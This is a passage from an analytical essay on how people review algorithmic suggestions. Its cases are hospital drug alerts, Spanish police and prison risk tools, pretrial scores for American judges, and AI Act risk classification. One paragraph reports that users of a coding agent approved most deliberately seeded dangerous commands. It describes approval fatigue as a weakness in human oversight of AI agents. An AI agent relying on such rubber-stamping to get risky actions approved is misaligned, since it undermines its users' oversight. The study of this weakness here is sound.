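The obvious remedy is to remove the alerts that clinicians always dismiss. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. They found that 11 of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

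The worst alert prompted physicians to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared more than 300,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99 per cent of the time. An expert panel traced the problem to timing, because the alert fired when physicians opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if the patient's records listed a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come to hospital for another reason. Neither problem has much to do with tired clinicians. Several of the other alerts existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital could not simply switch them off.

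Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a programme called "Clickbusters", in which clinicians and software experts reviewed alerts in ten steps. It reduced unnecessary alerts by 15 per cent, according to Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) in *Why do users override alerts?* The gain was worthwhile but took a lot of work, and it would leave most of the burden in place. When Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its carefully tailored software with a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates increased for certain types of alert.

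Masud and colleagues suggest a larger cut for allergy alerts, estimating that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress 52 to 70 per cent of them. In 70 per cent of their cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52 per cent of all cases the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. The lower figure is better supported, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may be the one that caused the reaction. Even a later dose does not show that the patient tolerated the drug.

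It is difficult to agree on which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether their hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone, and found "limited opportunities for doing it safely". A kidney specialist may not need a warning about kidney damage that would help a surgeon. Suppliers may also keep weak alerts because they fear liability if they remove one.

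Hospitals can instead keep the alerts and sort them into tiers by severity, so that clinicians know which to take seriously. The results have been mixed. In one hospital in van der Sijs's review, clinicians overrode 27 per cent of serious overdose warnings and 53 per cent of minor ones. The difference was much smaller for interaction warnings, where they overrode 85 per cent of serious ones and 93 per cent of minor ones. In the Boston practices that supplied the 96 per cent figure, clinicians overrode high-severity interaction alerts slightly more often than low-severity ones.

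When van der Sijs added severity levels to the text of alerts in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the extra overrides were of trivial warnings, but a label can also lead people to stop reading. Alruwaili and colleagues note that the evidence for tiering alerts, and for requiring clinicians to justify overrides, comes from single-site studies.

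### What clinicians write when they must give a reason

Many systems require clinicians to give a reason before overriding an alert. Van der Sijs expected this to make physicians reconsider, inform pharmacists and help hospitals correct the alert database. It appears to work best for correcting the database.

Prescribers in Alabama chose their override reasons from a menu. They most often chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8 per cent of overrides), followed by "Chart Review: No action" (29.1 per cent). They chose "Allergy information not correct" in only 0.4 per cent, although about half of the alerts concerned patients who had received the drug since the allergy was recorded. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expected the alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. A junior doctor in Newton's study said that nobody had explained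 how to respond: "So you just choose something that makes sense".

Prescribers don't give better reasons when giving one is optional. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which 53 per cent of prescribers gave no clinical justification, and more than 70 per cent of the overrides concerned critical interactions. "Will monitor" was a common reason in the Boston intensive care units. It may be true, but a hospital would have to check whether anyone monitored the patient.

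Free-text comments are sometimes more informative. Clinicians at Vanderbilt typed 85,886 of them in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Comments on the flu vaccination alert included "patient declined", "out of season", which points to a fault in the alert's timing, and "defer to primary team", which suggests that it went to the wrong person. Liu and colleagues also describe an alert elsewhere that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept replying that the patient was already on insulin, and researchers then found that the software was missing some earlier doses.

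Few hospitals have time to read tens of thousands of comments. Liu and colleagues filtered out entries such as "n/a", "ok" and what appeared to be passwords, then had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries as more complete than those of two physicians and about as accurate. Comments can therefore help a hospital fix its alerts. They are weaker evidence that an individual clinician thought about the patient, because someone who dismisses the flu alert every day can type "patient declined" without having asked.

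### Approval prompts for AI agents

The same fatigue that leads clinicians to override drug alerts leads people to approve an AI agent's requests for permission, because approving is the easier click. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, although they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error). The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing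 most prompts with that check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people might be more careful in real work. It is harder to dismiss the decline within sessions, from about 17 per cent of dangerous commands blocked early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. By then testers were approving about 95 per cent of dangerous commands, close to the 97 per cent approval rate for all commands in ordinary use.

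## What police, prison staff and judges do with suggested risk levels

Spanish police officers do a job much like the compliance officer's. They answer a questionnaire about a case, software suggests a risk level, and an officer keeps or changes it. Journalists and campaigners usually say that officers keep the suggested level about 95 per cent of the time, and an official gives a similar figure for prisons in Catalonia. American judges reject far more of the advice they get about whom to release before trial. These rates alone do not show that the Spanish reviewers are rubber stamps or that the judges provide better oversight. In one large American city, nine judges in ten did worse than the software when they overrode it.

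### VioGén and the 95 per cent

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for protecting women who report violence by a partner or former partner. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes how it works. When a woman reports an assault, an officer goes through an online form with her, which takes at least a couple of hours. The form covers earlier assaults, the man's behaviour (such as jealousy or drug use) and the woman's circumstances (such as pregnancy or economic dependence). The officer marks each item as present or absent, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a risk level.

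The level determines what protection the woman gets. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly. At the highest, they may guard her house or track the man's movements. Prosecutors and judges also receive the form and the level.

According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 study found that officers kept VioGén's automatic risk level in 95 per cent of cases, but the article does not name the study. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, repeats the figure without a source in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that the system, in effect, decides which protection each woman gets. The figure could not have supported that conclusion even when it was new, and it is now more than ten years old and predates two major revisions of VioGén.

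Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note in a poster that, in the version of the system used until 2024, officers could raise the automatic risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought the level was too high had to keep it, and that counted as acceptance.

An officer who knew in advance which women would report new violence would still have accepted nearly all the software's risk levels. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an evaluation from the University of Valencia, describes a study that followed 7,147 complaints for ten months. Women reported new violence in 14.3 per cent of cases, and the software had rated 79 per cent of those cases medium or higher. The other 21 per cent, about 3 per cent of all cases, had levels that proved too low. An officer who raised only those levels would have accepted 97 per cent, which is more than real officers did.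 This calculation is rough, because police protection probably prevented some attacks and the figures don't show which cases belonged at high rather than medium. Nobody seems to have published the more important figure, which is how many of those 3 per cent were among the 5 per cent of levels that officers raised.

Officers also use their judgement before any level appears. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires the officer to make an assessment, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether sex was forced. Under the current rules, officers can fill in the form as many times as necessary before the file goes to court, within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. An officer who disagreed with a level could change a few answers instead of overriding it, and the agreement rate would not reflect that disagreement.

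Still, according to a leaked document cited by AlgorithmWatch, the software gave one of its two lowest risk levels to 14 of 15 women who had gone to the police and were killed by a partner or former partner in 2014. In a sample of 407 cases that Martínez Garay describes, about 90 per cent had one of those levels, so 14 out of 15 is roughly what we would expect if the levels contained no information about who would be killed. The numbers are small, though, and protection may have saved some women at higher levels. Officers could hardly have done much better by intuition, since the psychologist in charge of VioGén puts the chance of a killing after a report at about one in ten thousand. The only correction officers could make was to raise the level, and in 2019 the ministry automated part of this by adding a second formula that looks for signs of lethal violence and can raise the level automatically.

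In some cases, though, there was evidence beyond the software's estimate. In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P., reported her husband's threats to the police. She had recordings in which he said that they would all end up dead. The officer accepted the software's estimate of low risk and reported it as the police assessment. Partly because of that assessment, a judge refused to stop the man's visits to their two daughters. Seven months later he killed both girls.

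### What changed in 2025

The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). Under new rules from the interior ministry's security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), which took effect in mid-2025, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. However, officers can still only raise the level and cannot lower it, and they must base their reasons on signs that the form does not capture.

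The rules also reduce the number of levels from five to four. The old bottom level, "not appreciated", was for cases in which the software detected no particular risk. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the name did not fit because some of these cases were followed by attacks, including serious ones. The rules now class these cases as low, and the other three levels are medium, high and extreme.

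The merger could raise the acceptance rate even if officers are no more deferential than before. Moving a case from "not appreciated" to "low" used to count as an override, but the two levels are now one. Eticas reports that 45 per cent of cases were at the bottom level, so a large share of the old overrides could have been of this kind. The merger also makes "low" less informative. Madrid's regional government has called for a review of the new protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating. That is a good reason to examine those files, but so many women are now rated "low" that many of the victims will be too.

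Repeated assessments give the police more chances to notice a mistake. After the first reassessment, officers must reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within 7 days and medium-risk cases within 30 days. The limit for low-risk cases is 60 days with court measures in force and 90 days without them. A woman whose risk is rated too low therefore waits longer for her next scheduled assessment, although new information or a new complaint should trigger one sooner.

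### RisCanvi and its validators

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves, attack others in prison or break the terms of temporary leave. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes the procedure. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner, in principle every six months, and enter their answers. The tool has a short version with 10 items and a full version with 43. The software returns a low, medium or high risk level, and one of about a hundred validators decides whether the level fits the information.

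Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated in an interview with AlgorithmWatch that the risk level validators choose matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". He also said that a low level does not guarantee a prisoner's release and a high one does not rule it out, so the figure measures agreement about risk levels, not parole decisions.

The RisCanvi figure, unlike the VioGén one, can be compared with an error rate. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) checked whether 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019 returned to prison within five years. RisCanvi's forecast was wrong for 28.5 per cent of them. It missed about 460 people who did return, 84 per cent of all who returned, and wrongly flagged about 70 who did not.

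If validators had changed 5 per cent of these forecasts and been right every time, 23.5 per cent would still have been wrong, and they would have confirmed more than four-fifths of the tool's errors. This is only an illustration, because Camps was talking about all of RisCanvi's ratings, not this group of releases. A forecast can also turn out wrong without having been careless. If a prisoner with a one-in-five chance of returning does return, "low" may still have been a fair rating, and no validator could have known better.

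But RisCanvi seems to have had room for improvement. Singh and Castillo built simple scoring models from the same 43 items. These models missed only 17 per cent of the people who returned to prison, but they wrongly flagged 43 per cent of those who stayed out, compared with 5 per cent for RisCanvi. Averaged over the two groups, the new models were right about 70 per cent of the time and RisCanvi about 55 per cent.

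For violent reoffending, earlier evaluations found the tool too harsh rather than too lenient. AlgorithmWatch reports that, in data from 2014, more than four in five predictions that someone would reoffend were wrong. To catch errors, validators need to know which outcome a level refers to, because the same tool can be too lenient about one and too harsh about another.

The level also influences people who never use the software. Martínez Garay finds that prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight when courts review decisions about prisoners, without allowing for how often those ratings are wrong. Even if a careful validator lowered a level, a prosecutor who could see the original might still cite it. According to AlgorithmWatch, a prisoner would find the rating very hard to appeal because judges regard the decision as the prison administration's.

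*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) offers some reassurance about how professionals use risk scores. The researchers asked participants to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison, then showed them the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and let them revise their answer. Participants moved towards the software's prediction and became slightly more accurate. Students and professionals, including some who work with RisCanvi, did better than people recruited online. However, all participants gave their own answer before seeing the software's, whereas a validator starts with the level the software has produced.

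### American judges and pretrial advice

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a recommendation and a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge is free to ignore both.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of how judges use this freedom. It covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. About 84 per cent of cases came with a recommendation to release, so the judges followed roughly 81 per cent of all recommendations.

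It is difficult to tell whether these overrides were right. If a judge detains someone whom the software would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. Judges may also override because they want to release more or fewer people in general, not because they disagree about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores instead. In their notation,

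ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A positive ΔM means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. To estimate the missing outcomes, they used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released many of the kinds of people whom strict judges detained, so their cases indicate how those people would have behaved.

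On average, the rate of missed court dates or new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher under judges' decisions than under the software's, or about 24 more people for every 1,000 released. When they used their discretion, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the software didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state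 address. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had about as much experience as the others.

Other studies have measured how often judges follow recommendations to release defendants. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release without conditions in 88 per cent of them. Judges followed that advice in 83 per cent of misdemeanour cases, 51 per cent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 per cent of violent felony cases.

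Judges also followed the tool unequally across racial groups. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions, judges granted it to 43 per cent of white defendants, 32 per cent of Hispanic defendants and 26 per cent of Black defendants. The Data Collaborative for Justice links this to factors such as criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool's recommendation already takes into account. A judge who is stricter than the tool because of an old conviction counts that conviction twice, which is an easy mistake to make because it feels like being thorough.

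The New York figures don't show whether stricter decisions prevented crime. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined this question. Judges who often followed advice to release defendants freed more than three times as many as judges who seldom did, yet the defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate. The stricter judges' overrides kept many people in jail with no visible gain in safety.

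Judges don't always do worse than the tool, though. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge a report from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, in some cases and withheld it in others. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the report did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge. A judge who largely ignored this tool may have been right to do so. Courts would need to test their own tool and their own judges before deciding which to trust.

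### Wrong scores and biased advice

None of these records shows directly whether people notice when a displayed score is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to check this in real work, much as deliberately seeded errors would. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores without knowing it.

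*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval, so they were not rubber stamps in the sense used here. They had other information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when a score didn't fit it. This is some of the best field evidence that human review can work, although it doesn't mean they caught most of the errors.

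*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a much worse result. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their review was a rubber stamp as a check on discrimination. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

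The difference is probably due largely to what a reviewer can see in a single case. A hotline worker can notice that a low score clashes with an alarming call, but discrimination is often invisible in one application, because each rejection may look reasonable until someone compares it with how similar candidates were treated. Telling the professionals to read each file more closely might not have helped much.

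### Why the agreement rates differ

The table brings these records together. Only the last three rows include evidence about whether people could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

| Setting | What the person decides | Suggestions followed | Quality of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, police | Whether to raise a risk level | About 95% | Unknown |
| RisCanvi, prisons | Whether a risk level is right | At least 95%, by an official's estimate | Unknown |
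| New York City courts | Whether to release without conditions, as advised | 30% to 83%, depending on the charge | Not measured, but unequal by race |
| Mid-Atlantic city courts | Whether to release | 88% of advice to release, 46% of advice to detain | Worse than the software for 90% of judges |
| Allegheny County hotline | Whether to investigate | Less often when the score was wrong | Some ability to spot errors |
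| Joint Research Centre experiment | Whom to hire or lend to | Equally often for fair and discriminatory advice | No protection against discrimination |

Much of the contrast between Spain and the United States comes from the kind of decision being measured. Spanish officers and Catalan validators confirm a risk level, while American judges decide what to do with a defendant. A judge can accept that a defendant is low-risk and still set bail because the charge is serious. If researchers compared RisCanvi's levels with parole decisions, agreement might fall well below 95 per cent.

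One reason VioGén officers accept so many of the suggested risk levels is that they can raise a level but not lower it. If they could lower levels and did so in one case in ten, their acceptance rate would fall to about 85 per cent, even if they read the files no more carefully. The rule has a sensible purpose, because a woman can be killed if her risk level is set too low. But it can't fully explain the high acceptance rate, because Catalan staff can raise or lower levels and reportedly agree with the software just as often.

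Caseload does not explain the pattern well. Police spend hours taking a woman's report for VioGén, while New York's judges together handled about 230 of these cases a day, yet the judges overrode more often. Heavy workloads may still make an individual reviewer more deferential.

Status is a more plausible explanation. Judges have independent authority, and Anwar and colleagues note that local governments generally cannot make them follow a tool, whereas police officers work under a national protocol and a chain of command. Yet hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores with far less authority than a judge. Judges of equal status also behave very differently from one another. In the RAND study, 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges' observable characteristics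 left half of this variation unexplained.

People may also choose the answer that is easier to defend. A police officer who raises a risk level commits colleagues to more work, because the protective measures for each level are compulsory. An officer who keeps "low" can say afterwards that the software rated the case low. For a judge, following the software's advice can be riskier than rejecting it when the advice is to release. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge, but nobody hears about a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble. That would help explain why New York's judges follow advice to release much less often when the charge is violent. It doesn't explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

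Angelova and colleagues found signs of this kind of caution among the weaker judges there. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, these judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again did not detectably change.

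## How far the evidence carries over to risk tiers for AI systems

A direct test would show people a wrong risk tier for an AI system and count how many accept it. No published study seems to have done this, although one could easily be missed in so new a field. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compares twelve public tools and warns that a poor one may give developers false confidence, but it examines only the tools and their reports, not what users do with them. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that tested whether people without legal training could classify systems accurately using a decision tree. It did not test whether they noticed a tool's mistakes.

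Kekatos and colleagues propose a study that would come closer. One of their platforms, CYBERFORT, has 109 users at 43 small companies, and its database records how long each answer took. They would compare answers given with and without AI help, and treat quick, favourable answers as a sign of rubber-stamping. They have not yet run the study, and the logs alone could not show what share of the AI's errors people catch. For now, any claim about the compliance officer has to rest on comparisons with people who do other kinds of work.

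### A similar job with planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a job much like the officer's. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The worker had to mark a figure above each table, attributed to an AI, as correct or incorrect. The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of every screen. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

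Workers caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they had to understand the rules to spot.

Most wrong risk tiers are probably errors of this last type. The officer would notice if the classifier had confused her chatbot with another product, but might not notice if it had misapplied the exemption for preparatory tasks. The 31 per cent could reflect one unusually hard case, since there were only ten tables, and a compliance officer should know her rules better than someone paid £1.95 for the whole task. Still, the radiology residents who were worst at working out the right category were also the ones who followed wrong estimates.

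### Taking the response that costs least

Clinicians follow wrong suggestions but dismiss most warnings, possibly because people choose whichever response takes less work. A doctor who heeds a drug alert has to cancel the order and find another drug, while overriding it takes a click or two. An officer reviewing an AI system's risk tier can confirm it with a click, but to dispute it she has to work out the right tier, write down her reasons and perhaps argue with the team that built the system.

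This explanation is an inference, since no experiment seems to have tested both patterns together. It is useful only if "cost" means something researchers could measure in advance, such as the minutes of work that follow each click. If "cost" also included blame, pride and boredom, the explanation would fit any result.

Beck and colleagues tested part of the idea. Half of their workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The workers who had to type rejected fewer figures, as the least-effort explanation predicts. They missed more errors (a lower catch rate) but also overrode fewer correct figures (a lower false override rate), so their accuracy did not fall. The extra work made people less willing to override, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The effect was weak, but typing a number is far less work than reopening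 a product team's compliance file.

As with anchoring, it also matters whose answer comes first. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They had already made their own predictions, so keeping them took no effort. The officer starts with the classifier's answer, so that is the one that takes no effort to keep.

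One of Beck's tables doesn't fit the explanation. The suggested figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but workers could recognise this only if they knew two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent accepted it, though that took one click. The other 79 per cent rejected it, and about half of them had to type a replacement. They evidently thought they had found a mistake and were willing to do the extra work.

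The mammogram experiments also fit poorly with the effort explanation. Changing a BI-RADS category takes about as little effort as keeping it, yet inexperienced radiologists missed four in five wrong categories. If effort explains this, it must be the effort of checking the image, not of changing the answer. Judges can usually reject a recommendation without much extra work, so the explanation gives little basis for predicting whether they will follow it. *Man and machine* reports that judges who saw one pretrial tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, and that several studies found frequent overrides.

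There is also some evidence that officials defer less than the least-effort explanation suggests. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public and use algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. However, people who defer without noticing are unlikely to report it in an interview.

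Effort seems to matter most when reviewers have no firm opinion of their own, because someone who thinks they see an error will often correct it even if that means more work. An officer who doesn't know what counts as profiling is unlikely to have a firm opinion on whether the software does it.

### How the settings differ

The table compares the officer's work with the settings where researchers have measured deference and overrides. The last column is a judgement about whether each difference should make her defer more or less.

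| Feature | Hospitals | Police, prisons and courts | AI risk tiers | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Seconds for an alert, longer for a scan | A couple of hours for a VioGén form | Perhaps an hour | Less |
| Volume | Up to hundreds of thousands of alerts a year | A steady caseload | A few dozen systems, then updates | Less habit, but less practice |
| Expertise | Clinical training, though not always in the task | Police, psychological or legal training | Often little legal training | More |
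| Feedback on mistakes | A later scan or a sick patient, sometimes | New violence or a new arrest, but not for people kept in custody | Rare without an investigation | More |
| Clear right answer | Usually | Only through later events | Often disputed | More |
| Who gains from an error | Rarely the reviewer, except in time saved | Rarely the reviewer, except in work or blame avoided | The company, if the tier is too low | More for "low", less for "high" |

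The difference in volume is a good reason not to apply the alert-fatigue figures to the officer. A prescriber may dismiss the same warning hundreds of times, but the officer classifies each system once and revisits it when it changes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study of the Allegheny County hotline, cites research suggesting that both complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance. The complexity of the officer's task could therefore make her rely too much on the classifier, but she may have an afternoon for it, so time pressure may add less to the problem.

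If the officer never learns which tiers were wrong, her trust in the classifier may depend mostly on the opinions she brought to the job. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all right for some workers and all wrong for others, and this made no difference to how they treated the next seven. Workers who can't tell which suggestions were wrong have little reason to change their minds about the tool. But those who viewed AI more favourably beforehand missed more errors.

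When the law is unclear, the best answer may be "I don't know, ask a lawyer". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. This would be a serious problem in borderline cases such as the CV software that flags a missing licence, because an officer who sees a definite tier may accept it when she would otherwise have sought help.

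### When a low tier saves money

People may also follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype, which researchers in public administration call selective adherence. In two experiments, they showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, did not find this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more careful.

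Extending this finding to risk tiers is a further inference, because a financial interest is different from a stereotype. The inference seems reasonable, since both give people a reason to prefer some answers. The officer can close the file if the rating is "limited risk", but "high risk" means documentation, logging and probably a difficult meeting, so she and her colleagues have a strong reason to look for a mistake in that rating.

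Suppose a company has 200 systems, of which 50 are high-risk. The classifier rates 44 of these correctly and 6 too low, and it rates the other 150 systems correctly. Staff accept every low tier but lower a quarter of the 44 high ones. This leaves 17 high-risk systems rated too low, nearly three times as many as with the classifier alone. Staff have made 11 overrides, so the agreement rate is 94.5 per cent, close to the figure for Spanish police. An auditor who worried only about excessive agreement would miss that 11 of the 17 errors came from overrides.

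Some of those disputes might never appear as overrides. If the classifier returns "high" for software described as something that "scores applicants", somebody can run it again and say the software "helps recruiters organise applications". Kekatos and colleagues rated thirteen compliance platforms on how well they prevent users from steering the AI towards favourable answers. Six platforms got the lowest rating, "none", and only one got better than "light". They inspected the code of two platforms and relied on public documentation for the rest, so the ratings indicate a risk but don't show that users do this.

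### New York employers decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 is a real case of companies classifying their own AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

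Two employers in New York could therefore use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether the law covers it. One might say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, which would exempt the tool. An employer benefits from claiming that human judgement carries the most weight, whether or not its recruiters exercise any. The Commission's draft guidelines reject a similar argument for the AI Act.

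For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices. They found audits for 18 employers and notices for 13. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

These figures don't show that employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, 124 had no New York vacancies at the time, and others may have sent notices privately. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring its duties. The same problem could arise under the AI Act if a company wrongly classifies a system as minimal-risk and doesn't disclose its reasoning.

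The published audits suggest selection more strongly. An audit calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects or favourably scores members of different groups. By a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the threshold, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers seem to have disclosed mainly good results, though the researchers say their data can't prove this.

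DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the New York State Comptroller evaluated the officials' work, the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the officials caught at most about 6 per cent of them.

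This may be the closest thing to a measured catch rate in AI regulation, and no classifier was involved. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed procedural failures, since officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A company that removed its classifier but still rushed its reviews could get equally bad results.

Public bodies also judge their own systems leniently, even though they have no profits to protect. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools and for carrying out some risk assessments only on a "consultative or voluntary basis". BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the state's motor vehicle department exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review, although state guidelines clearly define such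 systems as AI.

### Why fear of fines might push tiers up

Compliance staff may instead choose a tier that is too high because they fear a fine. *Null Compliance* cites research showing that cautious firms sometimes follow rules that do not apply to them, especially when the scope of a new law is uncertain. One New York employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. Some employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues imagined how their systems could be misused, and they probably rated them too high as well.

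Experiments have had mixed results on whether money makes people check more carefully. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, financial stakes made participants more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of workers, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best on a task they did not fully understand.

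The deterrent effect of a fine also depends on the chance of getting caught. Local Law 144 allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer puts its chance of paying the full amount at 1 in 50, the expected penalty is about $11,000. Employers may well have thought the chance was low, because three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. But publishing a bad audit could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

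Under the AI Act, fear of fines should affect decisions most when the choice is between prohibited and permitted, because the bans already apply. It should have less effect on the choice between limited and high risk until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. It may also be stronger in banks and hospitals, whose staff are used to inspections, than in a software company that has never dealt with a regulator.

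### Strong and weak predictions

The evidence best supports the prediction that reviewers will catch factual slips in a classifier's output far more often than misreadings of the law. Officers with little legal training will probably also accept many wrong tiers, since students, junior radiologists and online workers all did something similar on tasks they only partly understood. Nobody can yet estimate how often this will happen.

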